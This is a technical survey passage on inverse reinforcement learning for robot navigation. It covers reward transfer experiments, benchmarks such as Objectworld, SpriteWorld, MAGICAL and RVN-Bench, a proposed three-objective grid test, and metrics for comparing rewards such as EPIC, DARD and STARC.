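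The team trained the network by maximum causal entropy IRL on 1,004 tasks, with ten optimal demonstrations of each, and tested it on 173 tasks in new houses. For comparison, they trained a policy to copy the optimal actions directly, and a version of GAIL with an exact planner. They also fitted a network to the true rewards to show what a near-ideal learner could achieve. These were the success rates in new houses:

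| Method | Going to a place | Moving an object | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied policy | 17.2% | 0.0% | 8.5% |
| GAIL score, exact planner | 35.4% | 23.5% | 28.3% |
| IRL reward, exact planner | 39.4% | 32.1% | 36.4% |
| Network fitted to true rewards, exact planner | 62.3% | 70.6% | 65.7% |

(The overall figures imply a different mix of tasks for different methods, so the separate columns are a safer guide.)

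The rewards transferred much better than the copied policy, but the comparison favours them. The planner had a complete model of each new house, while the copied policy had to act on what it saw. The policy was also weak before any transfer, succeeding on only 40.3% of its own training tasks. For navigation in new houses, IRL beat GAIL's score by only four percentage points. On new navigation tasks in familiar houses, GAIL's score did slightly better, at 50.4% against 47.8%.

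Without the exact planner, most of the benefit disappeared. When the robot had to learn each task by trial and error from the IRL reward, it succeeded in 8.0% of tasks in new houses. Adding potential shaping based on the true optimal values to guide exploration raised success only to 14.9%. With the same shaping, the network fitted to the true rewards reached 57.5%.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the IRL rewards contain small random variations. These don't affect an exact planner that accounts for the large reward at the goal, but they can misdirect a robot that hasn't found the goal yet. Demonstrations from an optimal planner do little to remove these variations, because the variations rarely change the best route. So two rewards with the same optimal policy can still differ greatly in how easily a robot learns from them.

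### Averaging the rewards that fit

A learner that can't get more data still has to choose a reward, or at least a policy. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) sorts existing methods by how they choose. Some take any reward that fits, with no guarantee that it is the right one. Others choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss, which can be overcautious and hard to compute. A third group minimises the average loss over all the rewards that fit.

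Lazzati and Metelli favour averaging over the compatible rewards. As in Ramachandran and Amir's method, the planner then needs only the mean reward, which Lazzati and Metelli call the *centroid*. The set of compatible rewards is unbounded, so they average over a bounded part of it. They derive a formula for the centroid, so they do not need to sample rewards.

In the example with the trees, the centroid averages over every division of the 1.05 and gives grass and shade 0.525 each. A robot with this reward treats the short route as equivalent to 10.1 steps, whether it crosses shaded paving or a sunny lawn, so it narrowly prefers the 10-step detour on both streets. One of those detours is unnecessary and wastes 2 steps. Putting the whole 1.05 on one feature loses nothing if that feature is the right one, but otherwise loses the equivalent of 4.2 steps over the two streets. With even odds, guessing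 this way loses 2.1 steps on average, only slightly more than the centroid does, so the centroid's main benefit here is avoiding the larger loss from a wrong guess.

The average depends on how much weight each reward gets. Ramachandran and Amir's method can give equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1, but Lazzati and Metelli show that this favours some policies before the learner has seen any behaviour. Suppose turning left leads to one destination and turning right leads to either of two. If the rewards for all three come from the same range, the best destination is on the right two times in three. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose weights that make every policy equally likely in advance. It isn't obvious that this is more neutral, since having two options on the right is a reason to expect something good there. Lazzati and Metelli tested their method only in numerical simulations,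 and it requires knowledge of how actions work in the new environment.

The Bayesian method of Bajgar and colleagues keeps the whole distribution over rewards, so it can be used to choose where the next demonstration should start to reduce uncertainty the most. In the example with the trees, that might be beside a sunny lawn.

### Rewards that ignore appearance

*Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents FLORA, a system designed to prevent a reward from depending on irrelevant visual features. FLORA tracks points on the robot's gripper and the relevant objects in three dimensions, and gives the reward function only these movements. A language model writes a short program that turns the movements into a measure of progress, and an optimiser tunes the program's numerical parameters on five demonstrations.

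FLORA uses this measure as a potential and adds the shaping terms to a separate reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. In theory, errors in the program can slow learning but can't change the optimal policy. However, trials end after a limited number of steps, which leaves the same remainder as a deadline does.

The team tested FLORA's reward on a robot arm that had to open a box. They trained a new policy for 30 minutes on each of five variations: two shifted positions, a camera turned by nearly 45 degrees, and two unfamiliar boxes. The arm succeeded in 89 of 100 attempts with FLORA's reward, which stayed the same across the variations, compared with 12 with ReWiND's image-based reward and none with the success signal alone.

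None of the tests involved navigation. FLORA's other tasks were also for robot arms, where a few objects define the task and the system can track points on them. A navigating robot needs to account for the type of surface, such as lawn or pavement, and a reward based only on movement might be unable to distinguish these.

The guarantee also limits what FLORA can learn from a demonstrator, because the success signal alone determines what the robot prioritises. If that signal records only whether the robot reached the gate, FLORA gives the robot no more incentive to go round a flower bed than a progress model would.

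## How visual navigation benchmarks for reward recovery are built

A learner can infer the wrong reward and still reproduce the demonstrator's route, so a benchmark for reward recovery has to test more than whether the routes match. The possible tests depend mainly on what the experimenters know about the true reward.

### What the experimenters know

In the simplest case, a designer writes the reward and a program generates demonstrations from it, as in Rothkopf and Ballard's simulated pavement. The experimenters can compare the recovered reward with the true one, or use the recovered reward to plan a route in a new layout and measure how much true reward that route loses. They can also generate as many demonstrations as they like. But the program usually follows the same softmax rule that the learner assumes, so a good score is weak evidence of how well the learner would handle human demonstrations.

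Experimenters can also shape people's rewards through instructions, as Zhang and colleagues did in their virtual room. The experimenters then know which reward weights should rise, but not by how much. A learner that estimated the obstacle penalty at half its true value under every instruction would still pass this test, because its estimate would still rise when people were told to avoid obstacles.

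Nobody knows the true reward behind recordings of ordinary driving or walking, or behind the 15 doorway demonstrations that Kathuria and colleagues used. Researchers can test whether a recovered reward predicts held-out routes, or whether a robot that uses it behaves acceptably. If two rewards predict the same routes, researchers can't tell from the recordings which is right. The recordings do include real camera noise and lapses of attention, which benchmark designers tend to leave out.

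Using a simulator doesn't guarantee a known reward. In the CARLA tests by Wang, Dhiman and Atanasov, the simulated driver did not compare the costs of road and pavement, so there is no true pavement cost to check the learned one against. They also built terrain grids with known costs, using MiniGrid, software for making small worlds with walls, doors and objects.

### Coloured grids

Early work on deep IRL used Objectworld, a benchmark that Levine, Popović and Koltun introduced in 2011. It is a grid of 32 by 32 cells with coloured objects scattered over it. A cell has a positive reward if it lies within 3 cells of an object of one colour and within 2 cells of an object of a second colour. The reward is negative if the cell meets only the first condition, and zero otherwise. The remaining colours are distractors. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that they had little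 effect on its network, though the network overfitted slightly more than an older method as their number grew.

Objectworld places its distracting objects at random, so a learner with enough demonstrations can discover that they don't matter. The benchmark therefore tests whether a learner avoids being misled by chance patterns, but it can't test what happens when an irrelevant feature always accompanies a relevant one, as shade accompanied grass in the earlier example.

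Noise in these grids can affect either the choice of action or its outcome. In the 2015 experiments, the demonstrator sometimes chose an action at random. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which extends the grids to demonstrators with six different reward functions, describes a 30% chance that the agent moves in a different direction from the one it chose. A learner given the transition function can account for these slips, because the recorded action is still the one the demonstrator wanted. A random action is harder to handle because it is recorded in the same way as a deliberate one.

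More demonstrations don't always help. *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (2020) compared methods on Objectworld with between 8 and 512 demonstrations. The deep maximum-entropy method did very well with up to 256, but its error rose significantly at 512 and varied widely between the five training runs. A benchmark that tested only one number of demonstrations could have missed this.

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) argues for even smaller tests that each check one thing. In one, the agent has to reach the centre of a 5-by-5 grid, and it observes its two coordinates followed by 20 random numbers. In another, the demonstrator and the learner start in different places, so the demonstrations contain no information about the choice the learner faces.

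Two further tests check how a method treats the end of an episode. The agent can stop early in both, but each step earns a reward of +1 in one test and −1 in the other. Two implementations of GAIL matched the demonstrator when continuing was best, but did worse than random behaviour when stopping was best. A third implementation had the opposite bias. Many navigation tasks end at a goal or a crash, so this bias could raise or lower a method's score regardless of what it had learned about the demonstrator.

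### Rewards from pixels

There seems to be no standard benchmark for inferring navigation rewards from images. The closest is SpriteWorld, from *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Each task is an overhead colour image of 80 by 80 pixels, covering a grid of 400 cells. It shows terrain and three characters or buildings from the game StarCraft. One is the goal and the other two are obstacles. The demonstrator receives a reward of −8 for an obstacle, −2 for a grass tile and −1 for a dirt tile.

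The learner receives the image and a few demonstrations, and must infer which object is the goal and which ground is better. The experimenters then test the learned reward on a second image with the same objects in new positions, so a learner that only memorised the route would fail.

The team used SpriteWorld to test MandRIL, a method that first trains on 1,000 tasks to find network weights that adapt quickly to a new one. On 32 held-out tasks, it did well with fewer than ten demonstrations, even with objects that were not in the training tasks. A network trained from scratch needed about 20 demonstrations to do as well.

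SpriteWorld has known costs, several objectives and raw pixels, which is most of what a test of visual IRL needs. But the agent can move diagonally, so it can often go around an obstacle without taking any extra steps. A demonstrator that rarely makes mistakes would do this whether the obstacle's cost was 3 or 8, so its routes would contain little information about that cost. Moving the objects separates appearance from position, but it doesn't separate one aspect of appearance from another. If grass is always green, the test can't show whether the network has learned to avoid grass or anything green.

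The same paper tested MandRIL in the simulated houses that Fu and colleagues had used for language commands. In "unseen" houses, MandRIL succeeded in 82.6% of tasks and a network trained from scratch in 76.5%. Fu and colleagues had reported 36.4%, but by "unseen" they meant that their network had no data from the new house. MandRIL and the network trained from scratch learned from five demonstrations of each new task, along with images from all over the house.

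### What to hold out

*The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) has eight tasks in which a simulated robot drives to a coloured region or pushes blocks around. People demonstrate each task in one fixed arrangement. The tests change one thing at a time, such as the layout, the colours, the shapes, the number of blocks or the friction. Every episode of a task has the same length, so a learner can't infer the goal from when an episode ends.

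After training on ten demonstrations per task, the methods had these average scores, where 1 is a perfect demonstrator:

| Method | Original arrangement | New layout | New colours | New shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| GAIL | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

In one task, the robot followed nearly the same arc wherever it started. Layout mattered a great deal and shape hardly at all, which a single average over all the tests would have hidden.

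MAGICAL would need changes to test reward recovery. Hand-written rules score each episode as a whole, and a reward for individual states need not match those scores. Toyer and colleagues also chose demonstrations that let a person infer the goal, and ruled out obvious misreadings, such as thinking colour matters when it doesn't. This makes the tests fair but removes the ambiguity needed to test confounded features.

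Such coincidences can arise by accident. When Fu and colleagues' robot had to carry an object somewhere, a common mistake in the learned reward was to reward the robot for reaching the destination without putting the object down. This was probably because, in optimal demonstrations, the robot always puts the object down when it gets there.

### Simulated scenes, scans and robot logs

More realistic scenes usually come with less information about the reward. In *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (2018), an agent had to find objects in VizDoom, a first-person 3D environment. The team found it hard to write a success measure, so a person judged all 45 trials.

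Recent work often evaluates methods on tasks from other areas of reinforcement learning. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) evaluates recovered rewards on PointMaze by how often an agent reaches the goal. Because the task has only one objective, a reward that simply rises towards the goal could pass. In *GRACE* (2025), a language model writes the reward as a program. The paper tests this on BabyAI, a set of grid tasks with written instructions, using eight good and eight bad trajectories for each task. The program receives a coded grid rather than pixels, so the benchmark mostly tests whether the method can find the right rule.

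The main simulator for indoor robots is Habitat, which can load three-dimensional scans of real buildings. CARLA and MetaUrban simulate streets and pavements. Lee, Heo and colleagues (2026) point out in *RVN-Bench* that many Habitat benchmarks ignore collisions. The Habitat Challenge and GOAT-Bench don't count them at all, and HabiCrowd counts only collisions with pedestrians, so a robot could score well on these benchmarks despite hitting furniture.

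Robot logs contain real images and real human decisions, but they are much smaller. The four datasets that Lee and colleagues combined, including the SCAND campus recordings, total 54 hours.

### RVN-Bench

RVN-Bench uses scans of real interiors, with 800 scenes for training, 50 for validation and 50 for testing. A simulated robot with a radius of 18 cm receives 256-by-256-pixel colour images from a forward-facing camera, along with the relative position of its goal. The robot has no map and can move forward 25 cm, turn by 30 degrees or stop.

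Each goal is 4 to 8 m away by the shortest walkable route. If the robot stops within 36 cm of the goal, it gets a new one and continues from there, for up to 32 goals. The episode ends early if the robot takes too long or collides with anything. The simulator records a collision whenever a boundary stops a forward move short of the full 25 cm. Nothing in the scene moves, and the simulator doesn't model the physics of the impact.

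The benchmark also generates demonstrations, using a planner that has the true map. The planner widens every obstacle by more than the robot's radius to leave a safe margin, then finds the shortest route. To generate collisions, it widens the obstacles by less than the radius, so the route passes through gaps that are too tight for the robot. Each collision recording runs from 8 steps before the impact to 6 steps after it, with the image frozen at the moment of impact.

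Lee and colleagues trained imitation methods on 320,000 generated trajectories, about 828 hours of driving. In NoMaD-Neg, collision recordings replaced 6.25% of these. It trains one model on safe routes and another on collisions, samples eight routes from each, and is meant to choose a safe route that looks unlike the collisions. (As printed, the selection rule does the opposite, so the code presumably differs.) They trained the other methods by reinforcement learning on a hand-written reward. These were the results in the test scenes:

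| Method | Reached first goal | Average goals reached, out of 32 | Collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViNT (imitation) | 9.3% | 0.10 | 465.4 |
| NoMaD (imitation) | 75.1% | 4.52 | 31.0 |
| NoMaD-Neg (imitation with collisions) | 76.0% | 4.61 | 25.8 |
| PPO | 81.9% | 8.68 | 15.5 |
| PPO with a limit on collisions | 80.5% | 9.02 | 13.7 |
| DD-PPO | 88.6% | 13.90 | 8.7 |
| DD-PPO with estimated depth | 92.8% | 20.79 | 3.6 |

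The collision recordings reduced NoMaD's collision rate by 17%, but adding depth that another network had estimated from the image cut DD-PPO's by 59%, and true depth lowered it further, to 1.8 per km. The best method in the table would average only about 12 goals if every goal carried the same 7.2% risk of failure. It averaged nearly 21, so its failures must cluster at the first goals or in particular scenes.

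The team also tested three versions of NoMaD on a real robot, for 20 episodes each. The version trained on the robot logs reached the first goal in 6 of its 20 episodes, the one trained on the simulated data in 12, and the one trained on both in 15. The simulated set was 15 times larger, so the comparison doesn't show that an hour of simulated data is better than an hour of robot logs. All three versions still had more than 190 collisions per km.

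RVN-Bench was designed to test navigation policies, and it can't test reward recovery in its present form. The planner that generates the demonstrations takes the shortest route that leaves enough room. It excludes tight gaps even when they would save time, so there is no finite collision penalty to recover.

The hand-written reward wouldn't be a good ground truth either. It gives 1 for reaching a goal, −0.1 for a collision and −0.01 for each step, plus the number of metres by which the robot has come closer to the goal. The collision penalty is smaller than the reward for one 25 cm step in the right direction, and it greatly understates how much the robot loses by colliding. A collision also ends the episode, and each further goal would have added roughly 4 to 8 to the robot's total reward before discounting. The term for coming closer works much like potential shaping, so its size is hard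 to infer from behaviour.

To test reward recovery, RVN-Bench would need demonstrators that trade off several features with known weights, such as distance, clearance from furniture and floor type. It would also need floors with labels or changed textures, training scenes where some features coincide, and a planner that uses the recovered reward in the test scenes. The existing split between training and test scenes would still be useful.

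### A specification for a three-objective test

A much simpler world is enough to test whether a learner can recover three reward weights from images. A walker heads for a gate, and the weights set how much it cares, if at all, about collecting targets, avoiding obstacles and staying on the ground it prefers. The learner receives an overhead image of the layout, the rules of movement and recorded walks, but isn't told what each cell contains.

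The walker moves through corridors one cell wide and can't turn back. Each layout has four forks in random order. Both branches of a fork lead to the same junction, one in 10 steps and the other in 12. Apart from the items in this table, both branches are empty, sunny paving:

| Fork | 10-step branch | 12-step branch |
|---|---|---|
| Length | – | – |
| Target | – | One target |
| Obstacle | One obstacle | – |
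| Ground | Four cells of shaded grass | – |

Each step subtracts 1 from the reward. Reaching a target adds 0, 2 or 4, hitting an obstacle subtracts 0, 2 or 4, and each cell of disliked ground subtracts an extra 0, 0.5 or 1. That makes 27 combinations of true weights. Under the softmax choice model with $\beta = 1$, the walker takes the longer branch 12%, 50% or 88% of the time as the relevant weight goes from its lowest value to its highest. The walker can pass through obstacles and sometimes does, so the recordings contain evidence about how large the penalty is. The weights of zero test whether a learner infers preferences the walker doesn't have. The learner can estimate $\beta$ from the fork whose branches differ only in length.

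In the training layouts, all the grass is shaded and all the paving is sunny, so a demonstrator that dislikes grass has the same choice probabilities as one that dislikes shade. Whenever the ground carries a penalty, the test includes one demonstrator of each kind, for a total of 45 demonstrators. If the penalty were always for grass, a network biased towards that explanation would pass by luck.

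The held-out layouts separate them. With the highest ground cost, the walkers take the longer branch this often:

| Ground on the 10-step branch | Dislikes grass | Dislikes shade | Learner that splits the cost equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaded grass (training) | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Shaded paving (held out) | 12% | 88% | 50% |
| Sunny grass (held out) | 88% | 12% | 50% |

Designers can check for this kind of ambiguity before generating data. The econirl software tutorial *Gridworld navigation* recommends checking the rank of the feature differences between actions, and its own example has reward parameters that can't be identified separately. Here, the branches can differ in steps, targets, obstacles, grass and shade. The four training forks provide four independent comparisons for these five unknowns, and adding a fork with sunny grass provides the fifth.

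Each learner should train once on 10 recorded walks and once on 100. Moving from one weight to the next changes the log-odds of a choice by 2. The standard error of those log-odds is 0.2 to 0.3 with 100 walks, which is small enough to distinguish the weights clearly, but 0.6 to 1.0 with 10 walks, which makes some mistakes unavoidable.

The experimenters should then replace 1, 5 or 20 of the 100 training walks with walks through layouts where the grass is sunny. At the highest ground cost, an ideal learner that knows what each cell contains can tell the two demonstrators apart about 99% of the time with five such walks. If a network needs many more, the network or its training is at fault, because the demonstrations contain enough information. Repeating the test with a list of each cell's contents instead of the image would show how much of the error comes from vision.

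## How to measure whether a reward was recovered

When experimenters choose the walker's reward themselves, as in the three-objective test, they can compare the learned reward with the true one directly. They can also compare routes, count arrivals and collisions, or train a new policy on the learned reward and test it elsewhere. These measures often give conflicting results because each misses some kinds of error.

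### Comparing two rewards

The simplest measure is the root mean square error in the $n$ weights:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat w_i - w_i)^2}$$

The root-mean-square error between the true and recovered weights is misleading unless both sets are on the same scale. Weights of −1 for a step, 2 for a target and −2 for an obstacle rank every route in the same order as −2, 4 and −4, yet the error between the two sets is 1.73. Dividing each set by the size of its step weight fixes this, but if a learner recovers half the true step weight and gets the other weights right, the other weights will then appear doubled.

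A neural network has no single weight for grass, so experimenters have to measure how grass changes its output. They can give it two versions of a scene that differ only in four cells of grass, and compare the total reward along the branch. *DIML* (2026), a method for inferring the incentives behind the behaviour of interacting agents, also scores differences between actions, because adding the same constant to every action's reward doesn't change the agents' choices.

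Potential shaping is harder to remove. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores both shaping and scale. It first puts each reward into a standard form:

$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\, \bar m$$

Here $m(x)$ is the average reward for leaving state $x$, with the action and the next state drawn independently at random, and $\bar m$ is the average of $m$ over all states. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, and converts it to a distance between 0 and 1:

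$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

In a simple example, a walker on one of two slabs, one paved and one grass, can stay or cross to the other at each step. The discount factor is 0.5, and the true reward is 1 for every step that ends on paving. The learned reward is twice the true reward plus a shaping term, with a potential of 4 for paving and 0 for grass.

| Step | True reward | Learned reward | True, standard form | Learned, standard form |
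|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paving to paving | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Paving to grass | 0 | −4 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Grass to paving | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Grass to grass | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

1. *Average the rewards for leaving each slab.* For the learned reward, the averages are −2 from paving, 2 from grass and 0 overall.
2. *Adjust each step.* Add half the average for the slab it leads to, then subtract the average for the slab it leaves and half the overall average. Paving to grass becomes $-4 + 1 + 2 - 0 = -1$.
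3. *Correlate the last two columns.* One is exactly twice the other, so $\rho = 1$ and the distance is 0. The original rewards have a correlation of 0.71, which would have given a distance of 0.38.

A reward that gives 1 for staying put on either slab is wrong. Its standard form is 0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5, which has no correlation with the true reward's standard form, so the distance is 0.71. A walker who starts on the paving stays there under both rewards, so watching that walker wouldn't expose the error.

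The distance depends on which transitions go into step 3. If 90% of them start on paving, split evenly between staying and crossing, the correlation rises to 0.8 and the distance falls to 0.32. If all of them start on paving, the distance is 0, although neither reward has changed. Gleave and colleagues built a reward to exploit this weakness, which matched the true reward in a maze except for a larger, false prize in a place the robot rarely visited. The distance was 0.00005 with transitions from an expert and 0.017 with random movements, but 0.397 with a mixture of the two. They recommend using transitions that broadly cover the plausible ones.

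"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" also proves that a small EPIC distance limits how much true reward an agent can lose by optimising the learned reward, even in a new layout. However, the limit is very loose. For 100 slabs, five actions, a discount factor of 0.8 and rewards of 1 or −1, with every transition equally represented, it is useful only when the distance is below about 0.0000025. In practice, EPIC is more useful for ranking rewards than for guaranteeing performance.

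For a reward map, the standard form reduces to $\gamma$ times the reward of the cell the robot enters, minus a constant. The EPIC distance then depends only on the correlation between the two maps. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses the same shortcut. The distance can be small even when a learner makes rare but important errors. For example, a map might be 50% paving with a reward of 0, 49% grass with −1 and 1% kerb with −1. A learner that mistakes kerb for paving would have a distance of 0.10. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every cell would give the same distance, but would probably do less harm.

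### Distances that account for movement

The random pairs of states in EPIC's formula include impossible steps, such as a jump across the room. A network has never trained on those, so its rewards for them are arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, proposed DARD, which uses a model of movement to choose more realistic steps:

$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m_T(s') - m_T(s) - \gamma\, k(s,s')$$

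Here $m_T(x)$ is the average reward over only the steps the agent can take from $x$. The last term, $k(s,s')$, is the average reward for moving from a state one step beyond $s$ to a state one step beyond $s'$. The agent may not be able to move between these two states in a single step, but they are at least close together.

"Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions" tested DARD on a simulated agent that had to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. A network trained to predict a shaped version of the true reward produced good policies. Its distance from the true reward was 0.69 under EPIC but only 0.03 under DARD. DARD works poorly when all the steps available from a state have nearly the same reward, because noise then dominates the comparison. A robot that re-plans several times a second on a smooth reward map could well have this problem.

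Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, defined a family of distances that also ignore changes which average out over uncertain outcomes. They treat the penalty for slipping off an icy slab and the equivalent penalty for stepping onto it as the same. One version uses

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[R(s,a,S') - V^{\pi}(s) + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')\right]$$

where $S'$ is the random result of the action and $V^\pi$ is the value of each state under any fixed policy, such as random movement. It then divides each result by its length and measures the gap:

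$$d(R_1,R_2) = \frac{1}{2}\left\lVert \frac{c(R_1)}{\lVert c(R_1)\rVert} - \frac{c(R_2)}{\lVert c(R_2)\rVert} \right\rVert$$

A STARC distance of 0 means that the two rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) puts unrelated rewards near 0.5, but with ordinary Euclidean lengths this formula gives 0.71. A small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for a low worst-case loss, but only in the environment used to calculate it. If that environment changes, for example because ice melts, experimenters have to calculate the distance again.

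Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with actual loss was 0.856 for this version of STARC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. But distances estimated from samples can be far off. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward and a shaped copy of itself, when the correct distance was 0 and the maximum is 2. Their estimates still put the rewards they compared in the correct order.

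Missing transitions also make reward distances less reliable. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, point out that a 10 by 10 grid has at least 10,000 pairs of start and end cells, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of those transitions. They standardised randomly shaped copies of one reward, which should all have given the same value. EPIC's values had a standard deviation of 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing. Values varied less with their own distance, SRRD, which bases its averages on the transitions in the data and adds terms to cancel the remaining shaping.

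### Comparing behaviour in the same scenes

Held-out likelihood measures how well a learned reward predicts walks that the learner didn't train on:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_{\hat R}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The score depends on the choice model as well as the reward, so a badly chosen $\beta$ can make a good reward look poor. Most steps along a pavement are easy to predict, so the few choices that depend on the weights have little effect on the score. Scoring the forks separately helps with this. It also helps to report the true reward's score where possible, since even the true reward can't predict random choices.

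Angular error compares the recommended direction $\hat u_t$ with the direction $u_t$ that the person took, both as arrows of length 1:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \arccos(\hat u_t \cdot u_t)$$

Angular error treats all deviations of the same angle alike, whether the walker passes a bollard on the other side or walks straight into it.

The Hausdorff distance compares whole paths $A$ and $B$:

$$H(A,B) = \max\left\{\max_{a \in A}\min_{b \in B}\lVert a-b\rVert,\; \max_{b \in B}\min_{a \in A}\lVert a-b\rVert\right\}$$

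The Hausdorff distance between two paths is the largest distance from any point on either path to the nearest point on the other. A single bad position reading can determine the result. The measure also ignores order and timing, so a robot that follows the demonstrator's path backwards has a distance of 0.

### Counting outcomes

*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* mainly used expected value difference, the true reward lost by planning with the learned one:

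$$\text{EVD} = J_R(\pi^*_R) - J_R(\pi^*_{\hat R})$$

where $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the true reward $R$. This ignores harmless differences between rewards, but also harmful ones that don't affect the best policy in that scene. Gleave and colleagues give an example that works just as well with places on a walk. Someone prefers the café to the bench and the bench to the pond, but the learner puts the pond second. The difference is zero until the café closes.

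Success is the share of trips that end close enough to the goal. Success weighted by path length (SPL) also rewards short routes:

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{\ell_i}{\max(p_i,\ell_i)}$$

Here $S_i$ is 1 for a successful trip and 0 otherwise, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest route and $p_i$ is the distance travelled. *AffectSim* (2026), a benchmark for recognising people's emotions, uses a variant in which success means giving the right label. SPL suits robots that should take the shortest route, but it penalises detours the demonstrator wanted. If the route to the gate is 20 m through a flower bed and 30 m around it, a robot that drives through the flowers scores 1 and one that goes around them scores 0.67.

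Collisions per kilometre counts a scraped chair leg the same as a knocked-over pedestrian, and a robot that barely moves has few collisions. Interventions per 100 m depends on when the operator chooses to step in and where they put the robot afterwards.

### Training a new policy on the learned reward

The most direct test of transfer is to change the layout, train a new policy on the learned reward and score it by the true reward. The loss is

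$$J'_R(\pi'_R) - J'_R(\pi'_{\hat R})$$

where the primes refer to the altered environment. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this loss alongside the reward error in the original environment. Lazzati and Metelli define it so that the new environment can also add constraints.

Gleave and colleagues ran the test in a maze, with nine training runs for each reward. These are average returns under the true reward, where closer to zero is better:

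| Reward | Policy trained alongside it | New policy, same maze | New policy, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from comparisons of paths | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial IRL, state only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, state and action | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The policies that adversarial IRL produced during training looked excellent, but new policies trained on the same rewards failed even before the wall moved. The rewards were probably reasonable only along the original policies' routes. Fu, Luo and Levine had reported successful transfer with the state-only version in this type of maze, so the outcome may depend on details of training.

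The test result can also depend on whether training failed or how easy the reward is to learn from, not just on whether the reward is correct. Policies trained on the reward learned from comparisons beat those trained on the true reward when the wall was moved. Training on the true reward with the same algorithm and budget is therefore an essential control, and an exact planner is better still where one is available.

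### A wrong reward and a right one

Two constructed cases show how much the measures' results can differ. The first uses the shaded grass from the three-objective test. The walker's true reward subtracts 1 for each step and another 1 for each cell of grass, but the learned reward applies the second penalty to shaded cells instead. The walker and the learner's planner both take the 12-step paved branch rather than the 10-step branch with four cells of shaded grass.

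In the second case, a square pond 6 m wide lies between the walker and a gate directly opposite. Going around it on either side takes 12 steps of 1 m. The learner has recovered the reward exactly, but the walker goes left and the planner happens to go right.

| Measure | Wrong reward, same path | Right reward, different path |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the weights for steps, grass and shade | 0.82 | 0 |
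| EPIC, transitions from the original scene | 0 | 0 |
| EPIC, all combinations of ground and light equally common | 0.71 | 0 |
| Held-out likelihood, original scene | Same as true reward | Same as true reward |
| Average angular error | 0° | 15° |
| Hausdorff distance | 0 m | 4.2 m |
| Expected value difference, original scene | 0 | 0 |
| Success | 100% | 100% |
| Loss after retraining on sunny grass or shaded paving | 2 | 0 |

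The wrong reward scores better than the true one on angular error and Hausdorff distance. The mistake shows up only in the weights, in EPIC with suitable transitions, and after retraining in a changed scene. Success rate would not reveal it even in the changed scenes, because the robot still reaches the gate. SPL averaged over sunny grass and shaded paving would not reveal it either, because it is 0.92 for both rewards.

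Experimenters can avoid the false alarm at the pond by measuring how much lower the demonstrated route scores than the planner's route under the learned reward. In that example, the two routes score the same. An all-zero reward would pass this check too, so experimenters also need to test whether the learned reward distinguishes good routes from bad ones.

### When nobody knows the true reward

For real walkers and drivers, experimenters can't calculate the weight error, the distance to the true reward, or the expected value difference. They can still test predictions, preferably in scenes where features that coincided during training, such as grass and shade, appear separately.

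They can also ask people to compare paths. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how well a reward's ranking of paths agrees with a person's:

$$\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite ways. $X_0$ is the number of pairs that only the reward ties, and $Y_0$ is the number that only the person ties. If the person has a preference in all ten pairs, and the reward ranks seven the same way, ranks one the opposite way and ties two, the score is 0.67 out of a maximum of 1.

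In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 specialists to set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Policies trained on the final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time when the specialists saw this score while they worked, and 20% when they didn't. The groups had only six and five people, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) found that the score reliably predicted preferences between trained agents only with enough comparisons, and its main experiments collected at most 40 per run. The choice of paths also matters, because a reward that confuses shade with grass would score perfectly on pairs from the original scene.

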